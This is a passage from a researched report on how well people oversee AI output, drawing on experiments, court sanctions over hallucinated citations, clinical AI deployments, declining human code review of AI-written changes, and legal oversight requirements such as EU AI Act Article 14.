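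### From the laboratory to real work

Many of these experiments used members of the public who had little to lose. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants earned an extra £0.10 for each question. Professionals have more knowledge and stronger reasons to be careful, but they have less time and more cases. The trials with physicians show that expertise does not remove the problem, although most used short written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomized studies have tested AI that makes suggestions during a consultation.

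*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics where some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Researchers tried to identify those patients from the specialists' notes and did barely better than chance. They take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The test could miss a few harmful cases, though, and it does not show whether physicians rejected the assessments that were wrong.

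Most of the models are also out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors, so average accuracy in these studies is a poor guide to how accurate a person would be with a current model. Yazan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for questions that earlier chatbots had failed on and found that current ones could answer most of them. The experiments on how people respond to a wrong answer are less dated, because people still have to recognise an error whichever model made it. The remaining errors may be harder to recognise, since better models make fewer obvious ones.

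The experiments also lasted only one session, while real overseers may use an AI for years. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students. Those given GPT-4 did better during practice, but later, without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning greatly reduced this loss. If something similar happens to professionals, long use of an AI could weaken the skills they need to check it.

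### When errors are rare

The experiments planted errors at much higher rates than most overseers would tolerate in a real system. Errors affected 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment, half of the recommendations in the two trials with AI-trained physicians, and two of every three answers in the experiment on clarifying questions. People still missed many of them. In a pilot for the clarifying-questions experiment, 21 people each saw one broken requirement and one factual error. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the factual error.

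Rarer errors may be harder to catch because checking seldom finds one. Suppose a reviewer correctly flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer flags 240 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so most flags are justified. If only 10 are wrong, the reviewer flags 8 wrong answers and 99 right ones. After about a dozen false alarms for every error found, the reviewer may reasonably start to ignore mild doubts, and will then miss more errors.

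The best evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a target among other objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading an AI's answer is a different task, and none of the experiments on AI answers described here varied how often errors occurred. Chanda and colleagues came closest to a realistic rate, because CORA made its own errors and was wrong in about one case in eight. Physicians who had been right at first still deferred to its wrong answers in 17 of 48 cases.

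Rare errors can be harder to catch and still do less harm in total. At the rates in the visual search experiment, people reviewing 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in one condition and 3 of 10 in the other. But in the second condition, they would have to review all 1,000 images to find only seven targets. People reviewing a very accurate AI's answers face the same problem, because they have to read many right answers to find one wrong one and are more likely to miss it.

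## Records from courts, clinics and software teams

In experiments, researchers can count the errors people miss because they planted those errors themselves. Workplace records contain only errors that someone eventually noticed, but they cover professionals who are accountable for the results, over months or years, with errors occurring at their natural rate.

### Invented cases in court filings

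Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier court decisions. A citation gives the volume and page where the decision is published, so anyone who looks it up can quickly settle whether the decision exists. Chatbots sometimes write correctly formatted citations to decisions that no court ever made.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

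In 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. The first three quarters of 2026 had 462, 435 and 376 cases, and the fourth had 117 by then. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

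Some of the fall may reflect delays in finding decisions. The November figures imply that about 1,600 of the listed decisions date from before mid-May, assuming the second quarter's cases were spread evenly. The database contained only 1,455 then, so Charlotin must have found many of the earlier decisions later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

A fake citation enters the database only if someone noticed it, a court addressed it and Charlotin found the decision. Nobody has counted the filings in which people used AI and every citation was right, so the database cannot show an error rate or how AI-assisted work compares with work done without AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) covers a separate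 set of 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed British incidents, and attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, because that also depends on how many filings each group produces.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were to works that do not exist. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them, so scientific publishers, like courts, receive references that nobody looked up.

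### Two motions from draft to sanction

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama reconstructed how five false citations got past several lawyers. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 one of its lawyers, William Cranford, drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added the results without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. Lunsford did not read the first motion. He received the second on a Sunday evening, looked mainly at the facts and headings, and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes.

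The prisoner's lawyers looked the cases up. One citation led to a maritime injury case, and the only decision they could find under another cited name was from 1939 and concerned a traffic offence. The judge also searched for the cases and could not find them. Within days, the lawyers who had cited them admitted that ChatGPT had invented the citations. In July the court publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send the order to their clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The court did not sanction their firm, because the firm had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

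Nobody at the firm checked the citations, and cost does not explain why. Reeves knew that firm policy restricted his use of ChatGPT but did not comply. Cranford did not usually check citations that a supervisor had added. Lunsford assumed that Reeves had validated them, because in more than ten years he had never known Reeves not to. He said that supervisors mostly took the cases they added from earlier briefs.

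The lawyers were also relying on a heuristic, that a supervisor's citations are sound. It had worked because of where the citations came from, and it failed when Reeves changed the source. Butler Snow (2025) told the court that its corrected versions of the motions showed that the original points of law were correct. If so, the motions resembled false positive solutions, with right conclusions and invented support, and a lawyer who knew the law well would have had little reason to doubt them.

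An outside firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving these lawyers and found no other fabrications. With only five fabrications in about 2,400 citations, a random check of 100 would have had about a one-in-five chance of including any. Checking every citation before filing would have caught all five, and Butler Snow told the court it would now require this.

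### Checks that miss part of the problem

Some lawyers leave the checking to another AI tool. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Steven Feldman told a New York court that he had put a brief through AI programs three times before filing it. He had dropped his subscription to a legal database because of the cost, and said he had no time to use one at a law library. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. Judge Failla found much of his account incoherent, so it is poor evidence of how well the AI checks worked. After Feldman filed more false citations, she entered judgment against his client.

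Hicks describes several free tools from Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compare citations with real court records. But a lookup shows only that a decision exists, and someone has to read the decision to catch a false description of it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. When opponents complained of invented quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided.

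Lawyers who use specialised software still need to read the cases it cites. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. If better tools mostly eliminate fake cases, misdescribed real cases may make up more of the remaining errors. Opponents and judges will notice fewer of those, so the database could show an improvement partly because the kind of error has changed.

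### AI advice in routine care

In medicine, some unnoticed errors can be found later, because a missed disease often becomes apparent. Some of the best field evidence comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 463,000 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI software. The software marked images it rated as clearly normal, and it raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an image normal but it rated the image highly suspicious.

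With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests. The alert appeared in about 3,960 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in about 1,080 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and overrode it in the other 73%. Since only about one accepted alert in five led to a cancer diagnosis, many of the overrides were probably right, but only follow-up can show how many were wrong.

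The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Its 2026 results include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and are the usual measure of what screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that AI support did not greatly increase missed cancers, but it does not show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

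*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model from OpenAI, which took part in the research, read the clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These clinicians still ended about a fifth of visits with a red signal unresolved, though some of those signals were probably wrong, so the figure is not a rate of missed errors. The reviewers had only written records, so they could not detect errors caused by unrecorded symptoms. Patients' reports of how they felt did not clearly differ between clinicians with and without the tool.

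A widely used system can perform poorly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over about 38,500 hospital stays, the model flagged 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its flags were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers could measure the misses because they checked every stay for sepsis, including those the model had not flagged, which a log of alerts and overrides would have left out.

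Doctors who use AI may lose skill, as students who practised with GPT-4 did. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

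### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Software teams keep the most detailed records. A developer proposes each change to a program as a pull request, colleagues normally review it before merging, and the system logs every comment and approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose technology chief ordered staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month.

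The number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied more and more on automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout, human reviewers approved about half of pull requests without comment. The log doesn't record whether they read the changes carefully or not at all.

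Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a revert happens only if someone notices a defect and undoes the change instead of repairing it. If 4% of changes are defective and developers notice and revert half of those, they revert 2% of all changes. If the defect rate rises to 6% and they notice and revert only a third, they still revert 2%. With fewer people reading the code, developers could plausibly notice a smaller share of defects.

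Other figures leave the question open. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests that He and colleagues estimate at the April 2026 level of AI use. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether they repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers note that these measures miss defects that surface later, incidents in use and code that becomes hard to maintain.

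Evidence on later problems is mixed. An earlier study that He and colleagues cite, by some of the same researchers, found that when open-source projects adopted the AI tool Cursor, development sped up in the short term but the code became more complex in the long term. Other work they cite found that developers rewrite agent-written code more often. But a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help. None of these studies counted failures that reached users, which would be the most useful figure for an overseer.

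The pressure on reviewers also shows in waiting times. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

The company may not be typical, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and set a public target, and the researchers had no company without such a target to compare it with. But review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments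 per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others, though some of the others may also contain AI-written code that left no trace.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but it found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes. AI comments also need checking, and 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

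### What the rules ask of a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty of this kind. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

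This duty does not apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that EU sectoral law already covers. Those products can include medical devices. The stand-alone group includes AI that helps judges research the law, but lawyers' own chatbots and ordinary coding assistants normally fall outside the high-risk categories.

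The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the United States. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, existing law supports its legal claims. Discovery motions like those in *Johnson v. Dunn* come under separate certification rules. A 2026 amendment to one state's court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, more specifically requires filers to verify that the authorities exist and that the citations are accurate.

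| Rule | What it requires | Method for finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, EU AI Act | People able to understand, monitor and override the system | None in general; for most remote biometric identification, two people must verify each match separately |
| Cures Act exemption | Software whose basis a clinician can review | Review of the basis, by unstated means |
| Federal Rule 11 | A reasonable inquiry before filing | None in the text, but courts require lawyers to read each authority |
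| 2026 state court rule | Verification that authorities exist and citations are accurate | Look up each authority and compare it with the citation |

*Johnson v. Dunn* shows that awareness alone can achieve little. In June 2023 Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers by email that the output of language models can look perfectly researched and be entirely wrong. The lawyers had the training and authority to reject the citations, and firm policy required a full check. They met much of what Article 14 requires of overseers, although the article would not have applied to them. But the firm lacked a step at which a particular person had to open each case before the motion could be filed.

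A more specific rule would not have been enough either, because lawyers already had a duty to read the cases they cited, and several each left it to someone else. Courts respond by holding the person who signs the filing responsible. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a Delaware case from November 2026, a local lawyer received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The court found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two. Such penalties give lawyers a reason to check, but courts can impose them only after an opponent or judge finds the error.

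There is a good argument for leaving the method out of a general law. The AI Act covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, and no single check would suit them all. The new deadlines are meant to allow time for technical standards, which could specify tests for particular uses. Until the standards specify such tests, an organisation could have a trained person approve each output, as the software company did for many of its changes, without knowing how many errors that person misses.

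The Cures Act condition is more concrete, but its value depends on what the clinician can review. A doctor can compare a recommended dose with the guideline behind it, but has no similar way to check a sepsis score that combines dozens of measurements. A list of those measurements would not show that the model misses two patients in three. Clinicians can also review the basis for a recommendation and misjudge it, as some physicians did with CORA's sources.
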